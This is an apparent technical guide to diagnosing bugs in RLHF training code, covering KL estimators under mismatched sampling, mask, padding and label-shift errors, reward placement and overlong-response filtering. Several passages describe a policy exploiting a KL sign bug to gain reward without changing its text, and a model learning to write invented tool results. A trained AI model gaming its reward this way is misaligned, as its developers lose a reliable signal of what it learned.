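Pure sampling, where the program draws every token from exactly the distribution it later scores, limits how often a single response can have a very negative KL reading. The reference's probability of a response divided by the policy's averages at most 1, so this ratio can exceed $e^c$ in at most a fraction $e^{-c}$ of responses. A summed k1 reading of −3 or lower therefore occurs in at most one response in 20, and −10 or lower in at most one in 22,000. These limits hold for any policy and reference, so several readings below −10 in one batch are enough to rule out pure sampling.

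### Sampling from one distribution and scoring another

Suppose that the policy gives three tokens probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the reference gives them 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The true KL is

$$0.4 \ln\tfrac{0.4}{0.6} + 2 \times 0.3 \ln\tfrac{0.3}{0.2} = 0.081$$

With pure sampling, 40% of the k1 readings are −0.405 and 60% are +0.405. If the sampler always takes the most probable token, every reading is −0.405, regardless of batch size.

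For tokens that really come from a distribution $q$, the average k1 reading is

$$\mathbb{E}_q[d] = \text{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) - \text{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$$

With pure sampling, $q$ is the policy and the last term is zero. With any other sampling, the reading is negative whenever $q$ is closer to the reference than to the policy.

PPO subtracts $\beta$ times this reading from the reward, so a negative reading turns the penalty into a bonus. With $\beta = 0.05$, each token in the example adds 0.020 to the reward, and a 53-token response adds 1.07. If the program rescales the reward model's scores to a standard deviation of 1, as OpenAI's code does, the response's bonus is about one standard deviation.

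The bonus also grows as the policy moves away from the reference. If the probabilities change to 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33, the sampler still picks the first token, so the text stays the same, but the KL reading falls to −0.568. Hugging Face's *Training FAQ* warns that exploiting such a bug can be much easier than learning the reward function. In TRL's logs, objective/rlhf_reward would then rise above objective/scores.

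Switching to the k3 estimator makes the readings non-negative but doesn't fix the underlying fault. In the example, every k3 reading is 0.095, which is close enough to 0.081 that it is unlikely to raise suspicion. PyTorch's documentation page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate* states that k3 stays non-negative on tokens from another source but no longer estimates either KL divergence.

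A better check uses the full distribution at each position. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) replaces the log-ratio of the sampled token with the KL over all possible next tokens, which can't be negative. In the example this gives 0.081 even if the sampler always takes the top token. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) describes a version that uses less compute by calculating the most probable tokens' contribution exactly and sampling the rest. If the full-distribution KL for a few dozen responses is positive and their average k1 is far below zero, the sampling doesn't match the scoring.

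### Top-k, minimum length and temperature

Top-k sampling keeps only the $k$ most probable tokens at each position and rescales their probabilities to sum to 1. The bonus comes from moving probability to tokens the sampler never picks. If training halves the probability of every kept token and they remain the top $k$, the sampler produces the same text, but each reading falls by 0.69.

A minimum length creates a similar loophole because the sampler blocks the end token until the response is long enough. Before that point, the policy can give the end token 99% of the probability and divide the remaining 1% among the other tokens in their old proportions. Each sampled token then has a log-probability about 4.6 nats lower, again with no change in the text. Generating a few responses without the minimum length reveals this, since most will end immediately.

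Hugging Face's FAQ describes this case backwards, with a low probability for the end token and high probabilities for the other tokens. A version quoted in the forum thread *Negative KL-divergence RLHF implementation* gives the end token a high probability and the others low ones, and of the two arrangements only this one makes the KL negative. That version also lists unmasked padding as a cause.

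A missing temperature division usually does less damage. TRL's PPO program samples at temperature 0.7 by default. If it scored the three-token example at temperature 1, the average reading would be 0.057. Dividing both models' logits by 0.7 gives the correct figure, 0.164, so the penalty would be about a third of what it should be. This may be why the KL rose faster than expected when Huang and colleagues left out the division, though they don't give a reason.

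The same mistake can also make the reading negative while the policy is still close to the reference. For a policy of 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21, the true KL is 0.0008, but sampling at temperature 0.7 and scoring at temperature 1 gives −0.0075. The error is roughly proportional to the change in the policy, while the true KL is roughly proportional to the square of that change, so the error dominates early in a run. Averaging over many batches doesn't remove these small negative values, though an engineer could mistake them for noise.

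For PPO, Hugging Face recommends turning off top-k sampling (`top_k=0.0`) and nucleus sampling (`top_p=1.0`), which both exclude improbable tokens, and setting no minimum length (`min_length=-1`). OpenAI's original code also samples from the whole vocabulary. A short run with these settings can test whether one of these restrictions is causing the negative KL.

### A reported KL of −5,529.82

In the forum thread *Unstable PPO training*, a user describes a TRL run with a small Gemma model. The reward model was a classifier the user had trained to judge whether a paragraph answers a question. TRL skipped a batch because its average ratio was 2,373,949,488,889,856, above the threshold of 10. It also warned of a KL of −5,529.82. Logging then failed on NaN values, and when the user turned logging off, text generation failed too.

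An average can't exceed its largest member, so at least one token had a ratio of 2.4 quadrillion or more. Its log-probability was therefore at least 35.4 nats above the stored value. In the comparison of Adam versions, the largest increase was 0.6 nats.

Even a very large update can't explain this on its own. No probability exceeds 1, so the stored probability of that token was at most one in 2.4 quadrillion, and a sampler drawing from the stored distribution would practically never have picked it. The KL reading supports the same conclusion. If TRL summed it over each response, as its current version does, pure sampling would produce a value that low with probability at most $e^{-5529}$. If large updates had wrecked the policy but it was still sampled correctly, the KL would be large and positive.

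The remaining possible causes are log-probabilities from a different distribution, arithmetic that had already broken down, or tokens that the policy didn't freely choose, such as padding or tokens forced by a sampling restriction. The user tried another number format, an explicit end token, different gradient accumulation and a minimum length (which Hugging Face lists as a cause of negative KL), but none of these helped. A lower learning rate only delayed the failure, which would fit either a policy gradually exploiting a bonus or a numerical fault that worsens as the weights change.

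The thread ends without a diagnosis. It is one user's account, with no samples or full generation settings, so it can't show which fault is common. The next step in such a run is to inspect the token with the largest ratio, including its position, mask value and stored log-probability.

### A good estimate with a wrong gradient

*On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) explains why a good KL estimate can give a wrong gradient when it is used in the loss. Changing the policy's probabilities changes both the value of the formula at each token and which tokens are sampled, but differentiating the estimate accounts only for the change in the formula.

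Differentiating the k1 formula gives a gradient that averages to zero, so the penalty adds only noise. For k3, the gradient averages to that of the KL with the two models swapped, $\text{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, which Tang and Munos call "reverse" and other researchers call "forward". k2 is a biased estimate of the KL, but it gives the right gradient for a single token. Over a whole response, even k2 in the loss gives only part of the gradient, because it ignores how each token affects the text that follows.

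In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tested k1 and k3 in both places, training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems with programmatic rewards at four penalty strengths from 0.05 to 1. The table lists their results alongside the penalty's expected gradient with respect to the first token's logit in the three-token example. The optimiser subtracts the gradient, so a negative value raises the token's probability from 0.4 towards the reference's 0.6, as a KL penalty should.

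| Estimator and place | Gradient in the example | Training runs of Shah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | −0.195 (correct) | stable |
| k1 in the loss | 0 | unstable at several strengths |
| k2 in the loss | −0.195 (correct) | not tested |
| k3 in the reward | +0.005 | full or partial collapse at every strength |
| k3 in the loss | −0.200 | stable |

With k3 in the reward, the gradient is the gradient of the KL minus the gradient of the KL with its arguments swapped. The two almost cancel here, and the small remainder pushes the policy away from the reference. TRL's PPO program adds its KL penalty to the reward, so choosing its k3 option puts k3 in the reward. Shah and colleagues didn't use PPO, and a run with a reward model might not collapse in the same way, but the cancellation doesn't depend on where the reward comes from.

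Of the two stable combinations, k1 in the reward gave better models than k3 in the loss. At a strength of 0.05, its average advantage for Qwen was 6% on mathematics and 19% on science questions outside the training domain, and for Llama it was 16% and 4%.

A run can collapse even with a correct KL penalty, so a collapse alone doesn't show that the penalty has a bug. When Shah and colleagues also trained on rollouts from outdated versions of the policy, k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss each kept training stable at a strength of 0.005, while runs without a penalty became unstable. But *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) reports that a penalty of 0.001 in the reward didn't prevent collapse in a similar setting and lowered the best accuracy. The weaker penalty may explain the difference. In *ARMOR* (2026), however, penalties up to 0.1 also failed to prevent eventual collapse, and a penalty of 1.0 kept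 the run stable but stopped it from improving.

### Jumps, climbs and flat lines

Some rise in the KL is normal, since a policy can't improve without moving away from its starting point. Lambert's *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets* shows a healthy GRPO run of a 7-billion-parameter model in which the KL rises and then fluctuates while the programmatic reward climbs. Lambert adds that a very large KL usually means a bug or a broken model.

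After a sudden jump in KL, the first things to check are policy/approxkl_avg and the clip fraction for the updates just before it. If they jumped too, the KL jump reflects a real change in the weights, as in the early KL spikes with PyTorch's Adam. If they stayed level, the measurement probably changed, for example because the run resumed with a different reference model or new sampling settings.

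A single token can also cause a jump in a k3 log. A token with $d = -10$ contributes −10 to k1 but about 22,000 to k3. Sampling restrictions that make k1 negative can therefore appear in k3 as isolated positive spikes. If $d$ falls below about −88, $e^{-d}$ is too large for a 32-bit float and the reading becomes infinite.

The first test for a steadily climbing KL is a short run from the same checkpoint with $\beta$ ten times as large. If the slope hardly changes, the penalty isn't affecting the weights as intended, which using k1 in the loss would explain. If the KL climbs faster, the penalty may have the wrong sign, or the sampler may be producing negative KL estimates that the penalty turns into extra reward. If the curve flattens, the penalty works, and an engineer has to read samples to decide how much drift is acceptable. Hugging Face's FAQ suggests keeping the KL between 0 and 10,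 but TRL sums the KL over a response, so this range allows much less drift per token in long responses.

A KL that stays at exactly zero after the first updates calls for a comparison of three sets of weights, those of the policy, the reference and the starting checkpoint:

- If all three are equal, the optimiser isn't changing the policy.
- If the policy and the reference are equal but differ from the checkpoint, the program is updating the reference along with the policy, perhaps because both names refer to the same object in memory.
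- If only the policy has changed, the fault is in the scoring or the logging.

A log that rounds to a few decimals can also make a small KL look like zero.

### Runs without a KL term

Many current training runs have no KL curve. According to Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, $\beta$ is 0 by default in TRL's GRPO, and the trainer logs KL only if $\beta$ is nonzero. An older reply in the forum thread *Huggingface trl GRPO loss is always zero* gives the default as 0.04. Anyone who relied on the default when it changed would have lost both the KL penalty and the curve without editing their code.

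Lambert reports that the recipes for GLM-5, Kimi K3 and TMax (a method for training terminal agents) all omit the KL penalty. In the TMax experiments, a small penalty made collapse less severe but lowered the reward. He explains that in long tasks with tool use, the pressing problem is drift between the sampler and the trainer, which the KL to the starting model doesn't measure.

These recipes rely largely on programmatic rewards, which Lambert considers much less prone to over-optimisation than reward models, so they are weak evidence that RLHF can do without the KL as a warning sign. You can still measure the KL without penalising it, as in Lambert's example of a healthy run, where $\beta$ was 0. This requires keeping the reference model and running it on a sample of responses every few hundred steps. In TRL's GRPO, a tiny nonzero $\beta$, such as 0.000001, should restore the KL curve with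 almost no effect on training.

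## Errors in masks, padding and token positions

Losses, ratios and KL readings are sums or averages over the tokens that the completion mask selects. A mask error therefore changes both what the policy learns and what the curves measure, so the curves can look normal while the policy trains on the wrong tokens.

Wen and colleagues tested 13 combinations of newly released models and training frameworks and found 61 problems. In 12 of these, the framework's tokens or loss mask differed from the model's official release. Eleven of the 12 were silent, making up about a third of all the silent problems found. The loss fell as usual because the rest of each conversation still trained. This share may be lower in an established RLHF pipeline, because the study's representative workloads were supervised datasets and such mistakes are most likely in code for a brand-new model.

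### One sequence of seven tokens

A sequence of three prompt tokens (P1, P2, P3), two response tokens (R1, R2), an end token and one padding token has the completion mask 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0. The position shift drops the last output and the first label (labels are the tokens that the program scores). The mask must also drop its first value, as in Lambert's code. This leaves six output-label pairs, with the mask 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0.

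| Last token read | Correct label | Correct mask | Mask cut at the wrong end | Label without the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | P2 | 0 | 0 | P1 |
| P2 | P3 | 0 | 0 | P2 |
| P3 | R1 | 1 | 0 | P3 |
| R1 | R2 | 1 | 1 | R1 |
| R2 | end | 1 | 1 | R2 |
| end | padding | 0 | 1 | end |

If the programmer forgets to cut the mask, its seven values don't fit the six outputs and the program stops with an error. If the programmer cuts the last mask value instead of the first, the sizes match and the program runs without an error, but R1 drops out of the loss and the padding token enters it. The mask still selects three tokens, so a check on the number of selected tokens doesn't catch the fault.

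In supervised training, this error can make the loss too high at first and too low later. Suppose the losses on R1, R2 and the end token are 2.0, 1.0 and 0.5 nats, and the loss on the padding token is 12 because the model has never seen it. The correct mean is 1.17, but the faulty mean, which includes padding instead of R1, is 4.5. Once the model has learned that padding follows the end token, the faulty mean falls to about 0.5, below the correct value, even though the text has not improved. In a 500-token response, the same swap raises the starting loss by only 0.02.

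The fault is harder to detect in PPO and GRPO, because their first policy loss depends only on advantages and their first ratio and KL are normal. Later, the padding token's log-probability can drift by many nats, since the policy never has to generate that token, and this may make the KL negative. The most direct sign in the samples is that the opening of the response stays the same while the rest changes. For a one-word answer such as "Yes", the faulty mask includes only the end token and the padding, so the word itself gets no gradient.

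### Labels that the model has already read

A program that skips the shift still has seven outputs, seven labels and seven mask values, so it raises no error. The mask selects the right tokens, but the program scores R1 with the output at R1's own position, which the model produces after reading R1.

In supervised training, the loss starts very high because a pretrained model predicts the next token and rarely gives a high probability to repeating the current one. The loss then falls towards zero as the model learns to copy its input. Real text is never that predictable, so a loss close to zero on varied responses is a strong sign of this fault. The gradient also shrinks as the loss falls, and a model that has learned to copy will repeat one token when it generates.

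If an RLHF program scores each token with the prediction made after reading that token, instead of the prediction made before it, the update doesn't act on the choices that earned the reward. A positive advantage makes the policy more likely to repeat the token it has just read, and a negative advantage makes it less likely to do so. There is therefore no reason to expect the reward model's score to rise. If every pass that computes log-probabilities contains the same mistake, the ratio and KL estimate are normal at first. After that, the KL estimate can be positive or negative, because the program scores tokens that the policy did not sample at those positions.

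The opposite mistake is to shift the labels twice, which can happen if the calling code shifts them and a library function then shifts them again. The output at P3 then has R2 as its label. Predicting two tokens ahead is harder than predicting one, so the supervised loss falls but levels off too high.

### Prompt tokens in the loss

According to Lambert, a common silent bug is including prompt tokens in the policy loss, which inflates the loss and wastes gradient on tokens that the policy can't change. The inflation occurs in losses built directly from log-probabilities, but not in PPO's first policy loss.

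If the loss mistakenly includes prompt tokens, the effect on GRPO depends on how the program averages. All responses in a group share the same prompt and their advantages sum to zero, so if every token has equal weight, the prompt tokens' gradients cancel exactly on the first step. They don't cancel if the program averages over each sequence first. For example, suppose a 50-token prompt has a good response of 10 tokens and a bad one of 30, with advantages of +1 and −1. Each prompt token has a weight of 1/60 in the good sequence and 1/80 in the bad one, which leaves a net weight of 1/240. Over 50 tokens that adds up to 0.21, compared with 0.17 for the ten tokens of the good response. The update therefore pushes the policy harder towards imitating the prompt than towards the good response. If longer responses are better, the sign flips and the policy learns to avoid text like the prompt.

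Including prompt tokens also dilutes the metrics. Their ratios tend to stay close to 1, so if 12% of the ten response tokens were clipped on average, the clip fraction over all 60 tokens would be about 2%. The KL per token shrinks in the same way, and it can go negative if the policy gets worse at predicting human-written prompts. In the samples, this error may show up as responses that restate or continue the question.

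### Padding in the loss

Padding is easy to predict, so including it in a supervised loss lowers the average. If 20 response tokens have a loss of 1.5 nats each and 80 padding tokens have a loss of 0.01 each, the average is 0.31. The loss also drops quickly at the start of training, while the model learns to predict the padding. Batches with more padding have a lower loss, so plotting each batch's loss against its share of padding reveals the error.

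In RLHF, padding that isn't masked out enters the update with whatever advantage the program stores at those positions. In GRPO that is the advantage of the whole response, so training on a good response also makes padding more likely after the end token. This may never appear in ordinary samples because generation stops at the end token. If the model has also become more likely to produce padding at other positions, printing samples with special tokens visible can show it in the middle of a response. The ratio and the clip fraction look stable when the padding's probability is already near 1.

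Many programs use the same token for padding and for the end of a reply. A mask that excludes padding by token ID then also excludes the real end token.

### Tool results in the loss

An agent's transcript mixes text the model wrote with text it received, such as search results and web pages. Verma assigns a mask of 1 to the model's reasoning, tool calls and final answer, and a mask of 0 to tool results, user turns and system instructions. He describes this rule for supervised fine-tuning on tool use and also applies it to reinforcement learning.

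If the loss mask is all ones, the model learns to predict what a tool would return. It may then write a plausible search result or confirmation page itself instead of making the call and reading the real one. The supervised loss still falls smoothly, because the model can learn tool output like any other text. If 90% of the tokens come from the environment and every token has equal weight, those tokens make up 90% of the loss terms.

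If the loss mask includes text the policy didn't write, such as a web page, a positive advantage rewards the policy for the page's wording. The KL also loses its usual meaning, because the policy sampled only part of the text. Verma recommends building the mask segment by segment as the program assembles the transcript, because it's much harder to work out who wrote each token from the finished string.

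### An empty mask

Verma also describes a fault that removes every token from the loss. TRL's `assistant_only_loss=True` option restricts a supervised loss to the assistant's replies. It finds these replies using a pair of markers in the chat template, which is the fixed text and special tokens that separate one speaker's turn from the next. The template that comes with Qwen3.5, a family of open models, lacks these markers. Depending on its version, TRL then either stops with an error or returns a mask of all zeros and continues.

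The fix is to add the markers around the assistant's text in the template. According to Verma, the Qwen team rejected community changes that did this, arguing that masking belongs in the training framework.

Verma writes that the loss curve can look plausible while the model learns nothing, but he shows no log of such a run. If the mask is empty, the sum over selected tokens is zero and so is the token count. Dividing the two gives "not a number", or exactly 0 if the code guards against division by zero. A loss that looks normal would have to come from something else, such as an auxiliary loss or rows whose masks are not empty. The gradient norm of the masked loss is a better sign, because it must be 0. The samples match those of the starting model, apart from any slow effect of weight decay.

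If a row has no selected tokens but others in the batch do, its effect depends on how the program averages the loss. Lambert's code averages over each response and then over the batch, so a single empty row makes the whole loss "not a number" (NaN). If the program averages over all tokens at once, the empty row has no effect on the loss.

A correct mask can still have the wrong effect. GSPO, a variant of GRPO, computes one ratio for a whole response, so its loss array has one column where the mask has one per token. Verma describes how PyTorch broadcasts that column across the mask under two of TRL's averaging options, `dapo` and `bnpo`. A 300-token response then counts ten times as much as a 30-token one, although a sequence-level method should weight them equally. Verma's fix is to set `loss_type="grpo"`.

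### Rewards and values in the wrong column

PPO adds the reward model's score to the last real token of the response. Lambert warns against using the last column of the array, `[:, -1]`, which holds the padding token in the seven-token example.

The effect depends on how the program passes rewards backwards. Suppose the score is 1, the value model predicts 0 everywhere, $\gamma = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.95$. The correct advantages of R1, R2 and the end token are 0.90, 0.95 and 1. If the calculation runs through the padding, each padding token multiplies these advantages by another 0.95. One padding token leaves 95% of the signal, 30 leave 21% and 100 leave 0.6%. As a result, only the longest responses in the batch get close to the full reward or penalty.

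Lambert's loop stops at the last real token, so a score placed on padding never reaches the response. The policy then learns from padded responses only through the KL penalty and the value model's errors. In both cases, the logged score is correct because the program logs it before placing it on a token. The policy loss, the ratio and the KL also look ordinary, and the main symptom is a score that barely rises. GRPO doesn't have this problem because it gives the same advantage to every token in a response.

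GRPO can still take the score from the wrong position. A reward model built on a language model produces a number at every position, and the program has to use one of them as the score. Huang and colleagues explain that OpenAI's 2019 code uses the number at the last position of a fixed-length sequence, while its later summarisation code uses the number at the token before the end token. If the 2019 method is copied into a program whose responses vary in length, the program could use scores computed at padding tokens.

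The value loss needs the mask as well. In Lambert's code, advantages are 0 outside the mask, so the value model's target there is its own old prediction. If the loss includes those positions, their terms are 0 on the first pass and later pull the value model back towards its old predictions. If 80% of the positions are padding, the first logged value loss is a fifth of the correct one. The samples don't show this fault directly. Training may just be slower, because worse value predictions make the advantages noisier.

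### Signatures of the faults

These are the effects expected when there is only one fault and all log-probability passes share it. "Yes" in the last column means that all the curves can have a normal shape, even if some are at the wrong level.

| Fault | Loss | KL and ratio | Gradient | Samples | All curves normal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask cut at the wrong end | hardly changed in long responses | start at 0 and 1; KL may turn negative | misses the first token | openings don't change | yes |
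| Labels not shifted | supervised loss very high, then near 0 | start at 0 and 1; KL has no reliable sign | acts on repeating the current token | repeated tokens, or changes unrelated to reward | no |
| Prompt in the loss | higher if prompts are hard to predict | diluted | partly acts on the prompt | restated or continued questions | yes |
| Padding in the loss | supervised loss too low | diluted, or negative KL | partly acts on padding | often nothing visible | yes |
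| All-zero mask | 0 or "not a number" | no valid average | 0 | same as the starting model | no |
| All-ones mask over tool results | falls smoothly | mixes sampled and external text | mostly acts on tool output | invented tool results | yes |
| Reward in the last column | policy loss ordinary | ordinary | weak or missing reward signal | little improvement | all except the score |
| Value loss outside the mask | value loss usually too low | ordinary | value model partly tied to old predictions | nothing specific | yes |

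Adding ten columns of padding to a stored batch and recomputing the advantages, losses and KL can expose several of these faults, because correct code gives the same values apart from rounding. The batch should include a response that fills the full width, because if the mask is cut at the wrong end, the new padding will enter that response's loss. This test doesn't catch unshifted labels, or prompt tokens and tool results wrongly included in the loss.

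### Padding side and position indices

Padding can also change the log-probabilities of real tokens. A model's predictions depend on each token's position, and GPT-2 has a learned vector for every position index. If two padding tokens come before the text and the program counts them, the first real token gets index 2 instead of 0, and the model computes different predictions for the same text.

Huang and colleagues compared OpenAI's code with Hugging Face's version of GPT-2 on the prompt "usually" and the response ", he would", with two padding tokens. OpenAI's code places the padding after the prompt. To reproduce its logits, they moved the padding to the left and passed position indices that don't count it.

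| | OpenAI's code | Hugging Face version |
|---|---|---|
| Order of tokens | usually, pad, pad, comma, he, would | pad, pad, usually, comma, he, would |
| Position indices | 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 3 | 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 3 |
| First logit at "usually" | −35.287 | −35.287 |
| First logit at the comma | −111.304 | −111.304 |
| First logit at "he" | −111.515 | −111.515 |
| First logit at "would" | −122.698 | −122.698 |
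| First logit at the two padding tokens | −35.287, −35.287 | −26.940, −27.168 |

The logits agree at the real tokens and differ only at the padding, which is harmless as long as the program never uses the outputs there. OpenAI's code gives the padding after "usually" the same logits as "usually", so the last prompt column holds a valid prediction for the first response token. In the Hugging Face version, a prompt padded on the right would end in a column with a meaningless prediction. Left padding avoids this by placing the last real prompt token in the last column.

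Huang and colleagues computed the position indices themselves for the forward pass, but they warn against passing them to Hugging Face's `generate` function, which already adjusts for padding. Generation collapsed when they passed the indices to it.

Many newer models use rotary position embeddings, which depend on the distance between tokens. Shifting a whole text two places to the right therefore changes the results only by rounding error, but padding between the prompt and the response still increases the distance between them if the positions aren't corrected for it.

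Running one short text alone and again in a batch with a much longer text can reveal an indexing error that every training pass shares. The log-probabilities of the short text's real tokens should match between the two runs to within rounding.

### Leaving out responses that reach the length limit

Some programs deliberately set the mask to zero for a whole response. A response that reaches the length limit ends before the final answer, so a programmatic reward counts it as wrong. DAPO, a GRPO variant from ByteDance, introduced overlong filtering, which excludes such responses from the policy loss so that the policy isn't penalized for reasoning that might have led to a correct answer.

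kalomaze objects, in *Don't Exclude Rollouts From Your RL Training Runs*, that a policy can't learn to avoid something that never counts in its loss, and points to runs by Open-R1, a Hugging Face project, in which rewards rose while test results got worse. The Open-R1 team attributed this to small batches. On one dataset, the run with a batch size of 64 collapsed and the run with 128 did not. On the other, the run with 32 collapsed, the run with 64 did not, and the run with 128 looked to kalomaze as if it was heading for collapse. None of these five runs was compared with an unfiltered run, and kalomaze admits that there isn't enough evidence here to blame the mask.

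Zhou, Mang and colleagues (2026) offer stronger evidence in *EasyPPO*. They trained Qwen3.5-9B with PPO on 200 coding problems, with 512 responses per batch and a limit of 32,768 tokens. When they excluded cut-off responses from both the policy loss and the value loss, the average reward of completed responses rose, but the share of cut-off responses approached 100% and the overall reward stayed low. When they excluded none, the reward collapsed repeatedly. Excluding cut-off responses from the policy loss alone worked best, though the reward still dropped near step 160. On mathematics problems, excluding them from both losses also increased the share of cut-off responses and lowered the overall reward.

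The reason follows from what the value model learns. Let $p$ be the probability that a response finishes within the limit and $\mu$ the average reward of finished responses. If cut-off responses get 0, the average reward is $p\mu$. A value model trained only on finished responses $C$ learns to predict $V = \mathbb{E}[R \mid C] = \mu$. Zhou and colleagues differentiate this conditional average and get

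$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[R \mid C] = \mathbb{E}\left[(R - V)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \mid C\right]$$

The right-hand side is the policy update with both filters on. The update therefore raises $\mu$ but has no term to keep $p$ from falling. A policy that goes from $p = 0.9$ and $\mu = 0.5$ to $p = 0.2$ and $\mu = 0.8$ improves as measured by $\mu$, even though its average reward falls from 0.45 to 0.16. The equation assumes a perfectly accurate value model and treats each response as a single action, so it may not hold for individual tokens.

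If the value model is also trained on the cut-off responses, it predicts $p\mu$. Finished responses then have an average advantage of $(1-p)\mu$, which is 0.64 in the second case. This pushes the policy toward finishing even though its loss excludes the cut-off responses.

GRPO has the same choice in its group average. Take four responses, one correct, one wrong and two cut off:

| Treatment | Correct | Wrong | Each cut-off response | Sum over finished responses |
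|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 | +1.15 |
| Removed before computing the mean | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Set to 0 after computing the mean | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0 | +1.15 |

Removing cut-off responses before computing the mean leaves no net incentive to finish within the limit. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) compares this early removal with masking after computing the mean and with no mask, using a 7-billion-parameter model and a training limit of 8,000 tokens. With early removal, accuracy on finished responses rose, but overall accuracy fell and more responses were cut off. Masking after computing the mean gave results between those of the other two. At a test limit of 32,000 tokens, all three models were equally accurate, and the one trained without a mask wrote shorter responses.

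kalomaze criticises DAPO for masking after computing the mean, because the excluded responses still affect the baseline. But that is what gives finished responses their positive sum in the table, and the Skywork results suggest that a fully consistent exclusion is worse.

The benefit of filtering also depends on the length limit. In *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025), filtering helped at a limit of 8,000 tokens, where about 30% of outputs were too long at the start of training. The gain shrank at 16,000 and was almost gone at 24,000. At 32,000, the model trained without filtering scored higher, with 71.4% against 70.2% on the AIME 2024 mathematics problems and 48.0% against 45.1% on a coding test. The mathematics difference is weak evidence, since a single AIME score has a standard deviation of 0.7 points. *Part I* (2025), a comparison of training tricks for reasoning, also finds a clear benefit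 from filtering at 8,000 tokens and a tendency towards longer responses at 20,000.

Skywork reports no benefit at 8,000 tokens, which conflicts with both results. Different starting models and training data may explain the conflict, but none of the three studies isolates the cause. A short limit cuts off many answers that would have been correct, so their zero rewards are misleading. With a longer limit, a larger share of the cut-off responses are likely to be failures that the policy should learn to avoid.

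In *Breaking Training Bottlenecks*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested selective masking on coding problems. They masked a cut-off response only if it did not end in repetition, and then only with a set probability. When they masked every cut-off response, performance peaked early and then declined rapidly. Selective masking ended with higher performance than either full masking or none, but even with a masking probability of 30%, responses grew about as fast as under full masking.

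All of these experiments used programmatic rewards. A reward model, by contrast, may give an unfinished response a good score based on the fragment alone, so an RLHF policy may have little incentive to finish even without a mask. OpenAI avoided this by giving a fixed score of −1 to responses without a full stop in the required place.

Logging three metrics can reveal the problem: the share of cut-off responses, the average reward of finished responses, and the average reward of all responses. If the first two rise while the third falls, filtering is the likely cause. Skywork calls the share of cut-off responses the "clip ratio", which is easy to mistake for PPO's clip fraction.

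### Print the mask beside the tokens

The most direct check is to decode one batch with special tokens visible and print the mask value beside each token. Verma recommends doing this with at least one training example and estimates that it takes thirty seconds. The tokens and mask values should come from just before the loss is computed, after all shifts, because a mask that was correct when built can be wrong by then.

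For the seven-token sequence, with a score of 1, no KL penalty, a value model that predicts 0 and no whitening, a correct PPO program prints:

| Last token read | Label | Mask | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | P2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| P2 | P3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| P3 | R1 | 1 | 0 | 0.90 |
| R1 | R2 | 1 | 0 | 0.95 |
| R2 | end | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| end | padding | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The batch should include a short response, the longest one, one that reached the length limit and, for agents, one with a tool call. In each row, check the following:

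- The label is the token that comes right after the last token read.
- The first label with a mask of 1 is the first response token, and the last is the end token, unless the response was cut off.
- Prompts, tool results and padding have a mask of 0, and tool calls have a mask of 1.
- The score is on the last label with a mask of 1.

Printing a few rows can miss a fault that affects only unusual conversations. For supervised data, Wen and colleagues run every row through the framework's data pipeline and check that its tokens and labels exactly match a reference built from the official template and tokenizer. This check runs on a CPU before training starts, and it found 11 of the 12 token and mask problems before any other check did. An RLHF program can run the same check on its prompts, but it has to check response masks during training, when the policy writes the responses.

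## Outputs that repeat the prompt, loop or never stop

Samples can show faults that the training curves don't, but the same odd text can have several causes. One response that Huang and colleagues published has all three symptoms in this section's title. A one-billion-parameter pretrained model, with no further training, was asked to summarise a Reddit post titled "How do you get someone out of your head?". It repeated the title, then cycled through variants of one sentence about being in a relationship until it hit the length limit. A reward model scored this response −6.72, compared with −3.42 for the supervised model's summary and 2.87 for the PPO model's.

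The code worked correctly. The model had been pretrained to continue text but had not yet been trained to summarise a post and stop. An RLHF run would start with the same symptoms if the program loaded the pretrained checkpoint instead of the supervised one.

The first check is to run the starting checkpoint on the same prompts with the same generation code. If it shows the symptom about as often as the trained policy, the fault is in the generation code, the chat template, the supervised stage or the choice of checkpoint, not in reinforcement learning (RL). If the starting checkpoint writes normal replies, the RL run changed the policy.

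### Prompt text at the start of the response

Hugging Face's `generate` function returns the prompt and the response as one row of token ids. In Huang and colleagues' code example, the prompt is two padding tokens and the word "usually", and the program asks for four new tokens. The output is 0, 0, 23073, 16851, 11, 475, 991. The first three ids are the prompt, with 0 standing in for padding, and only the last four are the response. If the program doesn't cut off the prompt, every logged sample begins with it. (Id 0 is an exclamation mark in GPT-2's vocabulary, so this sample would begin with two stray exclamation marks.)

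Comparing token ids shows whether the program failed to remove the prompt or the policy repeated it. If the response starts with exactly the prompt's ids in every sample, including the padding, the program did not remove the prompt. If the policy repeats the prompt, the full row contains the prompt text twice, and the second copy will rarely be exact across a whole batch. The program should cut each row at the width of the padded prompt. Searching for the prompt as a string is less reliable, because decoding can drop special tokens or change spaces.

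Leaving the prompt in the response is harmless if it affects only the log. But OpenAI's reward model takes the prompt joined to the response as input, so it would receive the prompt twice. With prompts padded to 512 tokens and 53-token responses, the logged length would also be 565 instead of 53. Some inference engines return only the new tokens, and cutting the prompt's length from the start of their output would delete the beginning of each reply.

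Similar outputs can occur when the prompt lacks the marker that opens the assistant's turn, which the chat template normally adds at the end. The prompt then ends after the user's message, and the model may extend that message, start another user turn or write the assistant's marker itself. In Hugging Face's library, the option `add_generation_prompt=True` adds the marker. This option is unrelated to the markers that TRL uses to build a loss mask. You can test for this fault by printing the last few tokens the sampler receives, adding the marker by hand and sampling again from the same checkpoint.

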